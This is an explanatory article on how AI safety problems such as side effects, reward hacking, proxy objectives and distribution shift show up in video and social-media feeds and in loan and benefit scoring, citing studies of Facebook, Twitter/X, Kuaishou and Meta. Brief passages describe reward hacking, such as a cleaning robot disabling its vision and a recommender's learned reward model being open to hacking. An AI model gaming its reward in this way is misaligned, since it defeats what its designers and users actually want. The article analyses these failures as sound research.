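# AI safety problems in deployed recommendation, scoring and automated decision systems

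## How these systems work and which safety problems apply to them

Recommender systems, scoring tools and automated decision systems are software that organisations use to select what people see or to make decisions about them. A recommender system selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, products or job advertisements, for each user. A scoring tool assigns a person a number, such as their estimated chance of falling behind on a loan, which somebody then uses to make a decision. An automated decision system makes or largely prepares a decision about a person, such as whether a claimant qualifies for housing support. Lenders have used statistical credit scores since the 1950s, and most large video, shopping and social media services now rely on a recommender.

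AI safety is the field that studies how AI systems cause harm their makers did not want, and how to prevent it. The general problems its researchers describe, such as an objective that measures the wrong thing, do not require a highly capable system, although many of them have in mind machines far more capable than a video feed. Feeds and risk scores already expose very large numbers of people to these problems. The easiest way to see where each problem arises is to follow one recommendation and one application from beginning to end.

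### One video recommendation

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the feed of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The feed shows a typical user about 400 videos a day. The user watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends about 1.8 hours in the app.

Each time the user opens the app or swipes, the phone sends a request to the platform's servers. The library holds billions of videos, too many to evaluate one by one with a detailed model, so a step that takes less computation, called candidate selection or retrieval, first narrows them down, on this platform to several million. Many systems do this with a "two-tower" model, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) also uses one. One neural network turns the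 user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each video. The closer the two lists match, the better the candidate. Engineers can compute the videos' lists in advance, so the system can find candidates quickly by searching for the lists closest to the user's.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that first selects candidate videos and then ranks them. YouTube still uses these two stages but has changed how they work. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model adapted from Google's Gemini now supplies candidates by generating a short code for the video that the user is likely to click next.

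A slower model then predicts how this user would react to each candidate. The Disney+ homepage model in *DRanker* (2026) produces an engagement score for each title and an expected length of engagement. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, predicts many more reactions: its engineers' *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) lists the chances of a long view, a like, a follow and a comment among them. The usual way to turn such predictions into an order is to add them up with weights:

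score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × expected viewing time + …

On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, business goals determine the weights. The platform sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. Kuaishou has to do all of this in under half a second, for more than 400,000 requests every second.

The top video starts playing automatically. The platform logs whatever the user does next, whether a like or a swipe after two seconds, and engineers train the next version of the model on the log. Disney+ samples its logged interactions daily and keeps several months of them, which yields hundreds of millions of training examples. It retrains its models on these examples several times a week. YouTube's candidate model trains on roughly 250 million examples a day. However, the log contains reactions only to videos that an earlier version of the model selected.

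The Chinese platform's attempt to get people to go to bed shows how much this can matter. In the spring of 2022, it had 28 celebrities record short videos reminding viewers that it was late. For a random tenth of its users, engineers added a constant to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until one of the reminders had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues found that late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and that engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Their explanation is that reactions to the clips showed that users wanted more celebrity content than the recommender had been giving them, and that it served more of this content after its next updates. Random assignment establishes that the boost caused the rise, but the evidence for this explanation is more indirect, mainly the categories of video that the feed served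 afterwards.

### One application for a loan or a benefit

A loan application goes through fewer steps. The applicant fills in a form, and the lender adds a credit bureau's file and perhaps the history of a bank account. A benefit office uses tax, payroll and earlier claims records instead. Software matches these records to the applicant by name, date of birth or identity number, and a wrong match puts a stranger's debts or wages into the applicant's file.

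A scoring tool then turns the file into a number. Analysts have fitted it to past borrowers whose outcome they know, and the outcome is usually something like falling 90 days behind within a year or two. Suppose the tool gives an applicant a probability p of default. If the lender earns g on a loan that the borrower repays and loses ℓ on one that goes bad, lending pays on average when

(1 − p) × g > p × ℓ, that is, when p < g / (g + ℓ).

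If a lender gains 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, the threshold is a 10% probability of default. The lender approves applications below it and refuses those above it or passes them to an employee. This calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

Benefit offices more often use scores to choose which claims to investigate, and staffing tends to determine the threshold. An office that can check 500 of 10,000 claims investigates the 500 with the highest scores, even if the 500th score indicates only weak suspicion. Finally, outcomes go back into the records, but they are incomplete because a lender, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

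A feed user receives hundreds of recommendations a day, and hardly any of them matters alone, while an applicant may face one decision in several years and lose a home because of it. A platform's mistakes can average out over millions of swipes, but that averaging doesn't help a refused applicant.

### Rules, predictions and reinforcement learning

Much of the software in the second pipeline does not use machine learning. Programmers translate a law or a policy manual into fixed rules, such as rejecting a claim if monthly income exceeds the limit. If a rule divides a year's earnings evenly over twelve months, a person who earned 12,000 in one summer and nothing afterwards is recorded as earning 1,000 in January, when the true figure is zero. The rule repeats this error for every seasonal worker until somebody rewrites it. In a learned model, the weights come from past data rather than from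 a programmer, and even the developer has to measure the errors to know how they are distributed across applicants.

Real systems combine fixed rules with learned scores. The loan threshold is a fixed rule applied to a learned score, and so was the late-night boost for the celebrity videos.

Among learned systems there is a further distinction that matters for safety. The ranking model above makes one-step predictions: how will this user react to this video, now? Reinforcement learning trains a system over a sequence of steps. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is the measured quantity that its designers have told it to maximise. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

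return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Matveev and colleagues treat music streaming as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the listener's history and the action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the listener played, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose an old favourite earns 1.1 at once, but the bored listener then skips two tracks. An unfamiliar song earns only 0.1 but leads to two further tracks that earn 1.1 each. A system that maximises only the immediate reward plays the favourite. Over three steps the unfamiliar song returns 0.1 + 0.99 + 0.891, or about 1.98, so the reinforcement learner plays it instead. Planning ahead serves the listener here, but it also means that the policy can gain reward by influencing the listener's future state.

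Live products optimise for long-term reward less often than the term "reinforcement learning" suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats a YouTube recommender from 2019 as the clearest public case of reinforcement learning in a mature production system, but the learned policy did not run the whole recommender. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the separate stages of a recommender with a single model, and by June 2025 it answered about a quarter of requests in the company's two main apps. For one per cent of users, the model generates 512 videos, a second model assigns each a reward, and training makes the videos with high rewards more likely. OneRec increased time spent in the two apps by 0.54% and 1.24%. Matveev and colleagues point out that deployments like this one align the recommender with an existing ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. Their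 own system is designed to optimise over whole sessions, but they evaluated it on logged data and simulated reactions, not live listeners.

### The five problems

Much of the field's vocabulary for such failures comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* defines an accident as a situation in which a human designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Its running example is a robot that cleans offices.

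Two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective. The first is *side effects*. A cleaning robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to the dirt and its reward doesn't account for vases. The second is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its vision. The paper also includes under reward hacking cases where a measure tracks success well enough until someone makes it a target.

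*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training a system on an objective that people can judge but that is impractical to judge often. For example, a person could tell whether a robot had cleaned an office properly by inspecting it for a few hours. Training requires far more judgments than people can make this way, so designers use quicker signals, such as visible dirt, and the robot learns from those.

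The remaining two problems can occur even when the objective is right. *Safe exploration* is the problem of learning by experiment without causing damage. For example, a robot that tries out mopping strategies should not try a wet mop on an electrical socket. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh materials may ruin an office by using them there, and models often make such errors with high confidence.

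*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes the distinction between wrong objectives and faulty learning testable. Each of its small grid worlds has a reward function R, which the learning system observes, and a hidden performance function R*, which captures what the designers want. The paper calls a problem one of specification if R and R* differ, and one of robustness if they are identical. In one world, the system earns points for reaching a goal, but R* also deducts 5 or 10 points for pushing a box against a wall or into a corner. In the specification worlds, two standard reinforcement learning systems learned to collect R quite well but did poorly on R*. The researchers expected this, since neither system had any mechanism for handling the difference. The problem is worse for a recommendation feed, because nobody can write R* down. Kuaishou's engineers concede that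 the objectives corresponding to a "good" recommendation are not well defined, and they count hundreds of competing goals inside the company.

The problems enter the two pipelines at the following points.

| Problem | Video feed | Loan or benefit application |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Weights: a score built from likes, shares and viewing time has no term for lost sleep | Threshold: the lender's gains and losses fix it, whatever a refusal costs the applicant |
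| Reward hacking | Predicted reactions: a video can win viewing time without pleasing the viewer | Training target: recorded fraud stands in for fraud and partly reflects where investigators looked |
| Scalable oversight | Evaluation: engineers cannot ask every user about every video | Review: staff can study only some files closely |
| Safe exploration | Serving: users receive videos whose appeal is uncertain | Decision: a lender approves some risky applicants to learn whether they repay |
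| Distribution shift | Between updates: tastes and events move on | Score: a recession changes what the same records predict |

A system of fixed rules does not explore or maximise anything, so the problems in two of the rows barely apply to it. It can still cause harm that its designers never considered. A rule written for people with steady jobs will misjudge irregular workers, just as a model trained on data from the wrong people will.

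A test at Kuaishou gives a small example of an incomplete objective. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers built a reward for the next version of OneRec from playing time, adjusted for video length, with a penalty for explicit dislikes. One reason they gave was that the earlier, learned reward model was susceptible to reward hacking. When they trained on videos that the older pipeline had served, time in the main app rose by 0.165% while comments fell by 4.98%. Fewer comments do little harm, but as in the vase example, the objective left out something that the system then changed. When the engineers added data from videos that OneRec itself had served, comments rose by 6.39%, and nearly everything else they measured rose too. The reward had stayed the same, so the earlier drop in comments depended on the training data as well as the objective.

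Amodei and colleagues wrote that software that only makes recommendations to human users typically has relatively limited potential for harm, and they contrasted it with machines that control industrial processes. The claim is plausible for their example, a speech system, but less so when the recommended video plays automatically or when an official with a heavy caseload confirms whatever the score suggests. The one deployed system of this kind that they discuss at any length is ad placement. If an algorithm displays popular ads in larger type, those ads gain more clicks, look more popular still and can end up permanently dominant. They argue that operators usually notice such a loop and lose revenue only temporarily, but this estimate leaves out the effects on anyone other than the operator.

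### Harms that are not accidents

Raji and Dobbe address this omission in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They tested three of the five problems against real cases, all from before 2020, to see whether the vocabulary explains what went wrong.

Two fatal car crashes illustrate the problem of safe exploration. Uber and Tesla were both collecting data from public roads to improve their driving software, so everyone involved should have expected it to fail at times. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an operator on board as a safeguard, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" among the causes. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot crashed fatally near Williston, Florida.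 The driver could have taken over at any moment but did not. The NTSB cited over-reliance on automation and a poor method of checking that drivers were paying attention. A better exploration algorithm would not have addressed the problems the NTSB found in either case.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's recommender that exposed subscribers' private records. A class action followed, and in 2010 Netflix cancelled its recommendation contest. Video records are among the best protected personal records in the United States, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that protection. Companies had not meaningfully changed their practices in response to compulsive viewing among young people, which carried no comparable legal risk. Raji and Dobbe argue that calling such harms side effects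 hides the fact that one party sets the objective and another is harmed.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years for an oncology adviser. Because privacy law kept patient records out of reach, the system learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt when a new cancer drug was approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They say the programme ended as a consequence, but by their own dates the drug was discovered in 2018 and M. D. Anderson had broken with IBM by 2017. The example still supports the weaker point that using a proxy because the real data were unavailable produced a tool no physician trusted with an actual patient.

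They conclude from these cases that safety research should study errors in engineering practice as well as in design, test its categories against real incidents, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe. Part of their criticism is misplaced, because Amodei and colleagues explicitly set privacy, fairness and economic effects aside as separate subjects, and they discuss human checks on exploration, including the difficulty of making such checks practical. The three cases were also picked to match three categories, so they cannot show how often organisational failures outweigh technical ones. They do show that a technically correct diagnosis can leave out the cause that somebody could have removed.

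The definition of an accident also leaves out harms that the operator foresees, because it covers only "unexpected" ones. The short-video platform earns its money from time spent in the app and sets its ranking weights accordingly. When it launched the bedtime campaign, it acknowledged that excessive late-night viewing can deprive people of sleep. The extra viewing that followed was an accident in the 2016 sense, because the campaign's stated aim was to reduce viewing, but the late-night viewing that the feed encouraged during the rest of the year was not. Similarly, if the lender's scores are accurate, nine out of ten applicants exactly at the 10% threshold would repay, and the lender knows this when it rejects them. An objective that matched the operator's aims more closely would not help these people, because the system already pursues what the operator wants. In the Netflix case, a privacy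 statute and a lawsuit changed the operator's incentives.

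## What feeds are built to maximise

The weights in a feed's ranking formula determine how much each predicted reaction adds to a post's score. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports that Twitter's formula in April 2023 had terms for ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A full ranking algorithm often has hundreds more terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024), which followed a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute.

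Take an invented feed with two posts to put in order. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply. Post B starts arguments, so it has a 0.06 chance of a like and a 0.08 chance of a reply. With a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on replies, the scores are

A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30

B: 1 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.86

Post B ranks first, even though users are more likely to like post A. Post A would rank first only if a reply counted for less than two thirds of a like.

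Suppose the platform also asks users whether a post was worth their time, and 70% would say yes to A but only 30% to B. If the platform adds these shares to the scores with a weight of w, A has 0.30 + 0.70w and B has 0.86 + 0.30w. A moves ahead once 0.40w exceeds 0.56, so w must be above 1.4, compared with the weight of 10 on a reply. But the platform has to predict the answers of people it never asked, and one platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A weak model's predictions stay close to the average. If it predicts 55% for A and 45% for B, w must exceed 5.6 before A comes first.

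Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several things that "maximising engagement" can mean. A company has overall goals, such as revenue or the number of people who use the service each day. Its teams have targets for the next six to twelve months and measure their progress against a group of users who do not get the new features. To decide whether to launch a feature, they usually run an experiment for a week or two. The ranking formula contains only predictions about one user and one post. Companies care most about retention, meaning that users keep coming back, but a model cannot easily learn how a single post affects it. Engineers want to weight the predictions in the formula to produce the most retention, but finding the right weights takes many large, long experiments. Data from ordinary use are misleading because users differ in ways nobody records, and the industry has no agreed method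 for setting the weights.

### How a higher score can leave users worse off

Every term in the formula is a proxy, and the formula leaves out most of what users and designers care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when maximising such an incomplete objective does damage. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of all of them. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the system increases that objective step by step for as long as it can. Cutting an omitted attribute raises the objective whenever it frees resources for an included one, so if the system settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

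"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure. If the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, the total is 16. Optimisation first raises the total to 20, when all four stand at 5, so a check at this point would show an improvement. But the objective can still rise, and optimisation continues until revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

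The loss stops there because a negative value for diversity would not free any attention in this example. The general theorem assumes that cutting a neglected attribute always frees something. It also requires that, for any level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, which tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Under these conditions, optimisation pushes utility below any given level, provided the neglected attribute can fall far enough.

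The theorem applies to a fixed objective, whereas platforms constantly revise their weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can help. Each update improves the outcome if the designer keeps changing the objective to include whatever currently matters most, and the system neither wastes resources nor moves too fast between updates. But a feed's designer would have to notice that well-being has become the scarce attribute, and well-being was left out of the objective because nobody could measure it.

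A platform that wants nothing except happy users can fail too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. Their model splits each user in two. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model takes its preferences to be what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, and the user then continues without thinking about it. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 loses interest. It gains an average value v per item for as long as it wants to be there, and after each item that interest survives with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.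 The expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the part of the session that system 2 wants and the second covers the part that it does not. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

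| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 9/10 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 9/10 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 5/6 | 9/10 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

A platform that looks only at session length cannot tell the last two rows apart. If it can change only moreishness, it will raise p until the visit is worth nothing to the user, because sessions keep getting longer up to that point. If it raises p slightly further, the user quits, after a long period in which engagement only went up. When moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit to the user rise together at first and diverge later.

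In the model, users return only if a visit leaves them no worse off. A platform that optimises for retention can therefore rule out harm when users return, but it cannot tell whether their benefit was 0.1 or 7.5. Ruling out harm depends on users judging their own benefit correctly, and someone who uses an app compulsively may return even when it leaves them worse off.

Neither model shows that real feeds move in the harmful direction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) makes a conceptual argument that they might, because quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly from those reactions. Cunningham and colleagues report something closer to evidence. Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality, especially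 in politics and health. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that survey respondents rated the posts with the greatest reach "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

By then Facebook had already tried to replace its engagement signals with better ones. In late 2017 its users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than they used to. That December, according to Metz's report on internal documents for CNN Business, the company quickly came up with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account how the people involved knew each other.

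Facebook announced the change publicly in January 2018, when Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would now also favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". This public aim is compatible with the internal worry about falling engagement, because a friend's comment is both engagement and a plausible sign of a relationship that both people value. The metric's weakness is that an angry comment can earn points too.

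That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the MSI overhaul gave publishers an incentive to produce more divisive material, the *Wall Street Journal* reported (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). His example was a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people who attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience.

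Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India also complained that the change had forced them to be more negative on Facebook, according to a 2019 internal report described in Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. About 14 months after the launch, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, which covered the findings, cautioned that such content might have risen regardless of the algorithm. Facebook said the change was meant to encourage meaningful social interactions, as its name suggests, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

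None of this evidence compares users under the new weights with similar users under the old ones, so it doesn't show how much of the anger MSI caused. Publishers and parties also had an interest in blaming the algorithm. Facebook's later decisions are harder to dismiss. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, its researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The company reduced the weight of the angry reaction, which limited the spread of such posts, and later cut the weight to zero. In 2021, as Cunningham and colleagues recount, it also stopped raising political posts because of predicted comments and shares, which were among the reactions MSI was meant to encourage.

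### An audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of ranking. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. They needed the chronological set for comparison because an angry feed might simply reflect a user's choice of angry accounts.

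Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged which emotions the author expressed, which they felt while reading it, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how far left or right it leaned, whether it expressed hostility to the other political side, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological tweets.

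| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | n/a | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the political out-group | n/a | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the out-group | n/a | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | n/a | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets also expressed more sadness (0.22 SD) and anxiety (0.23 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed that platforms want people to enjoy their visits. Readers reported slightly more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

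As the last row of the table shows, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Their stated preferences therefore don't explain why the algorithm amplified political anger.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on these answers. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's selection. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the reader's opponents disappeared, and hostility fell because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who choose their own political content may therefore hear less from those they disagree with. A variant that used hostility to break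 ties between equally rated tweets avoided most of this problem, although the researchers tested it on the same small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every tweet, whereas ordinary users scroll past some. It measured reactions right after each tweet, so it provides little evidence about lasting changes in attitude on the platform. The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because users tend to follow accounts that it has shown them. If authors have also learned to write what the algorithm promotes, the comparison understates its effect.

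A later study of the same platform, by then called X, points to the weight on replies as a likely cause. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and asked them about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from the accounts users followed matched their values reasonably well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

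Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that went against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. With that weight, post B in the invented example would score 2.22 and post A 0.64. The explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues had only 961 reactions from 149 people and did not test it by changing the weights.

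### The case for engagement

A click takes little effort, but it is still some evidence of what a user wants, and platforms have far more clicks than survey answers. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that platforms rank by engagement because it makes people come back. Several experiments support this. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts per day than others. Cunningham and colleagues add that the ordinary feeds in such comparisons rank posts by many factors besides predicted engagement, so the differences cannot be attributed entirely to engagement ranking.

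Chronological feeds do not reliably offer better content either. In the 2020 experiments, they increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the default feeds also used quality scores. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that today's default feeds and chronological ones are not the only options.

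Economists have also tried to measure how much personalisation benefits consumers. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) summarises a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay. Personalised rankings raised consumer surplus substantially compared with showing everybody the same bestseller list, although some consumers gained much more than others. This is good evidence that learning from behaviour can help people, but it applies only partly to social media, because buying a product involves spending money and usually some thought, while replying to an insult may involve neither.

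Survey answers can also mislead. People may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or say they want documentaries and then never watch one. The retention experiments are therefore a real objection to replacing engagement with surveys, but a weaker one to combining the two, because the weights that produce the most engagement this month do not always produce the most retention.

In two experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a company relying on a two-week test would have made the wrong decision about how to rank content. Facebook removed some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch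 time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

### Surveys and written interests in live feeds

The simplest way to bring users' judgments into ranking is to ask a random sample of users about individual posts, train a model to predict their answers, and add the prediction to the score. Random sampling helps because a small minority of users accounts for most likes and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys.

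Meta has tested survey answers as a ranking signal on a large video feed. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in December 2024 and January 2025. Answers to this question predicted whether a user would come back the next day better than engagement signals did, and better than answers to two other questions, which asked whether a video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests. The engineers then trained a model on the answers and used it to adjust scores in the last stage of ranking. In a 14-day experiment on live users, engagement, retention and content quality all improved.

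The result shows that a survey can help a platform without reducing engagement, but it is weaker evidence about whether users were better off. The survey question correlated at 0.63 with the one about time well spent, so the two overlap only partly, and Meta favoured the version that best predicts return visits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user may fully intend to return for content that is barely worth the time. Fourteen days is also a short period, given that the effect of Facebook's quality terms reversed over two years.

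Meta's other approach lets users write down what they want. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind two Instagram features, Your Algorithm and Tune Your Explore. A language model infers interests from a user's recent activity and describes them in plain words. The system drops those with too little support in the user's history and displays some of the rest. The user can delete an interest, such as "Reality TV", or add one, such as "Painting", and later inferences cannot override the edit. When a user adds an interest, the system searches for matching videos, temporarily raises their scores and can reserve a few of the top places for them.

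In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. In 41% of the rejected cases, the user had watched the content without any personal interest in it, so the recommender had wrongly inferred interest from viewing.

Users' edits to their interests change the feed. On the day users added interests, they received a matching video for 79.6% of them on average. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, so Guo and colleagues switched off parts of the system for random groups of users. Removing all the parts that serve added interests reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Of this, 13.7 points came from the dedicated search for videos, 11.1 from the reserved places and 8.7 from the higher scores, although the split depends on the order of removal. A stronger filter that also demoted similar content reduced the reappearance of deleted interests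 by 11.8% compared with the existing filter.

Among people who had declared an interest, videos that matched it received likes 11.55% of the time, against 9.90% for other recommendations. Users also gave them more than twice as many positive signals for every negative one. Yet users were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds, and spent 10% less time on each. People may say they want things that hold their attention less well, or the system may be worse at choosing videos about painting for someone whose taste in painting it has never observed. The comparison was not randomised, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The study also does not report whether people who used the controls were more satisfied with Instagram as a whole.

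Controls also work only if people use them, and Cunningham and colleagues found that usage is often low. A survey model applies to everyone's feed, including those of people who never open a settings page.

### What platforms optimise for in 2026

The engineering papers companies published in 2026 describe feeds that still rank mainly by predicted engagement, with other signals added. Bakhshi and colleagues write that most large recommenders rely on clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, and their own survey model only adjusts the result. CLEAR feeds into Instagram's existing ranking models rather than replacing them. The Disney+ homepage model predicts engagement and how long it will last. Epstein and colleagues still had to take their figure for the weight X gives replies from its 2023 code.

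Some companies have distanced themselves from pure engagement ranking. Two Pinterest employees wrote in 2024 that it "can surface content that is low-quality" or even harmful, as MediaPost reported. But KGI's review of platforms' ranking signals found that the use of surveys was "far from pervasive". The workshop's figure of five out of seven was more favourable, but its participants came from large companies and had an interest in the subject.

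Companies still judge a new signal by whether it retains users. Milli and colleagues note that companies that rely on advertising have a reason to keep people on their platforms for longer, and that stated preferences may be hard to prioritise if they reduce use. The live experiments with surveys and quality scores succeeded by the companies' own standard, because use eventually held steady or grew. They do not show what a company would do if its users asked for a feed that they would spend less time on.

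## When a score predicts the wrong thing

Engagement is a proxy for what a feed's users value, and scoring tools depend on proxies too. The outcome a scoring tool learns to predict, called its label, must be something an organisation records. Hospitals keep better records of bills than of illness, police record arrests but miss many crimes, and benefit offices know only what their investigators concluded. A tool can predict any of these records accurately and still select the wrong people.

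Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing care to patients whose predicted costs exceed $7,000 a year. Anna and Beth both have four chronic conditions and are equally ill. Anna lives near a clinic and costs $8,000 a year. Beth works shifts and has no car, so she misses appointments and costs only $6,000. A perfect cost model predicts these amounts, so the hospital gives the extra care to Anna but not to Beth. More data would not help Beth, because the predictions are already correct. If each condition costs $2,000 a year for people with Anna's access to care and $1,500 for people with Beth's, the first group qualifies with four conditions and the second needs five.

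### A health-risk algorithm in American hospitals

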